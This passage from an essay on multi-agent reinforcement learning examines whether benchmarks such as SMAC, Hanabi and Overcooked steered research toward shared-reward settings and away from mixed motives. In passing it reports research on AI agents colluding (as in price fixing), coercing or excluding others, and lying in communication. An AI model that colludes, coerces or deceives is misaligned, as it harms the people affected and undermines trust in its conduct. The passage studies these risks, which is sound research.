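VDN can represent this table exactly. It gives each agent a value of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, since 3 + 3 = 6, 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. Both agents then learn to cooperate every time, but only because summing the rewards removes the temptation to defect. In the original game, these agents would keep cooperating with a stranger who always defects, and score 0. Leibo and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the Melting Pot agents they trained with shared rewards.

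Papoudakis and colleagues released a software library, EPyMARL, with their comparison, and many researchers have used it since. It summed the agents' rewards even in the warehouse and a foraging game, which both naturally reward each agent separately. According to *EPyMARL 2.0*, the announcement of a later version, users can now keep the rewards separate, but the sum remains the default. MAPPO and IPPO work with either setting, while VDN and QMIX work only with a common reward.

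For their comparison, Papoudakis and colleagues used another kind of conversion to make two originally competitive MPE tasks fully cooperative. They controlled the opponents with policies they had trained in advance, so only one side was learning.

Software like this makes a shared reward the easiest thing to study. That may help explain why value decomposition became, according to Singh and colleagues, the most common way to develop new cooperative methods. Performance on SMAC can't be the whole reason, because IPPO and MAPPO did about as well there as value decomposition, yet only about 16% of the newer papers used MAPPO.

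Existing research may also have shaped SMAC. The first QMIX paper came out in 2018, a year before SMAC, and all six of its authors were among SMAC's ten. They had a method for teams with a shared reward and then helped build a benchmark for such teams. This wasn't improper, and publishing their raw data allowed others to check the result. But because QMIX came first, SMAC can't have caused the interest in value decomposition, although it may have prolonged it.

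### Did researchers neglect conflicts of interest?

The 75-paper and 29-paper collections included only cooperative research, so they can't show how much attention other problems got. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) allows a comparison for one part of the field, methods in which agents learn to send each other messages. It includes a table of 32 such methods. Researchers had tested all 32 in cooperative settings, 5 of them also with mixed motives and only 1, IC3Net, with competing agents. IC3Net learned to communicate only when doing so helped.

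This imbalance is striking because one would expect lying to appear in communication. But the survey counts some games with individual rewards as cooperative, so a few of the other 27 methods may have involved a mild conflict of interest between agents. Three of the methods date from 2016, before Hanabi and SMAC became benchmarks, which suggests that the imbalance predates them.

A shortage of suitable games doesn't explain it either, at least in recent years. Skrynnik and colleagues compared 28 environments and labelled 10 as cooperative, 10 as mixed, 5 as both and 3 as competitive. The labels are loose (SMAC counts as both, although teammates share every reward), but researchers who wanted a mixed-motive environment in 2024 had several to choose from, and most papers still used the same few environments.

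Earlier research makes the four games seem less responsible for the field's focus on pure common interest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the computer scientist Sarit Kraus was already urging researchers to study mixed motives in 1997, and that a 2005 review of cooperative machine learning dealt mostly with pure common interest.

Dafoe and colleagues were more worried about a different imbalance, the attention given to games of pure conflict such as chess and Go. They used keywords to sort the multi-agent work that papers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of these citations went to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a rough guide, but the gap is large. They therefore welcomed Hanabi and Overcooked as part of a move towards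 cooperation, and these two games may have broadened the field.

### Research on conflict went on in parallel

Dafoe and colleagues also wrote that researchers would need to study mixed-motive settings, "where problems of trust, deception, and commitment arise", as well as common-interest ones. They devoted much of the paper to how agents could make credible promises, and warned that skills useful for cooperation could also help agents exclude or coerce others.

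Other researchers had been studying agents with separate goals for years. Studies of negotiation between software agents go back to the 1990s. In 2017, Leibo and others at DeepMind published experiments on sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions instead of a single choice. By 2020, several groups were training agents to play Diplomacy. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the Diplomacy agent Cicero used centralised training with decentralised execution, the arrangement common in SMAC research, so some of the field's tools did carry over to agents with separate goals.

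Some of the most effective critics of the popular games had helped to build them. Mikayel Samvelyan, Jakob Foerster and Shimon Whiteson helped to create SMAC and then to write the SMACv2 paper, which exposed SMAC's main flaw. Edward Hughes worked on both the Hanabi benchmark and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Joel Leibo co-wrote *Open Problems* and then led the work on Melting Pot, where most scenarios have mixed motives.

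These researchers very likely noticed what their games left out. But many more people used the benchmarks than built them, and someone who downloaded SMAC to test a new method had no particular reason to read a paper about trust and commitment.

### What else could explain the pattern?

Computing time partly explains why researchers tested so narrowly. SMAC is one of the most computationally demanding environments in the field, so researchers didn't choose it to save computing time. Once they had chosen it, though, the time it required discouraged them from adding more maps, more training runs or a second environment. The comparison of nine methods took 138,916 hours of processor time, or nearly 16 years on a single processor, not counting the search for good settings.

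Researchers may also have favored some games because their theory is cleaner. SMAC's designers chose cooperative problems partly because they are easier to evaluate and partly for their practical uses. Two-player games of pure conflict have an even cleaner theory, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their popularity.

Researchers also need to compare results. Skrynnik and colleagues think SMAC became popular because researchers have to show that a new method works in a well-known environment. The October 2026 paper on support-preserving distillation says it uses the same maps and data as earlier papers so that scores remain comparable. This is sensible for any one paper, but if every paper does it, the field can keep using a benchmark long after its flaws are known. Reviewers may also favour familiar tests, but none of these papers measures whether work on SMAC was easier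 to publish.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives different reasons again. The report, whose 44 authors include Foerster, Hughes and Leibo, calls the risks from groups of advanced agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied". It says this is partly because such groups are rare outside tightly controlled settings, and partly because many problems with single agents remain unsolved. It doesn't blame game benchmarks, though it says that much work on cooperation in AI deals only with common interests.

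Hammond and colleagues divide failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals miss a chance to do better) and collusion (agents cooperate where they shouldn't, as in price fixing). Hanabi, Overcooked and SMAC can show only miscoordination. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

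Miscoordination still happens, though. For one of the report's case studies, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Under the two sets of rules, drivers pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hu and colleagues found the same kind of clash between Hanabi agents, so the years of research on shared-reward games addressed a real problem.

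The report is an informed judgement about priorities by people who work on these risks, published by a foundation that exists to support such research. It doesn't count papers or compare funding, and it predates many of the studies of language-model agents in the previous section.

Nobody has yet shown that the popularity of these games caused the neglect of mixed motives. Tessera and colleagues argued in 2025 that the design of test environments limits how robust agents can become, and supported this with experiments in which agents learned only what a game required of them. Testing whether researchers respond to benchmarks in the same way would mean labelling several hundred papers by reward structure, from well before 2019 to the present, and checking whether groups that adopted SMAC turned away from mixed-motive problems more than other groups did. Even if they did, this would not prove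 that SMAC was the cause, because the researchers most likely to adopt it would be those who already preferred to study teams with a common goal.
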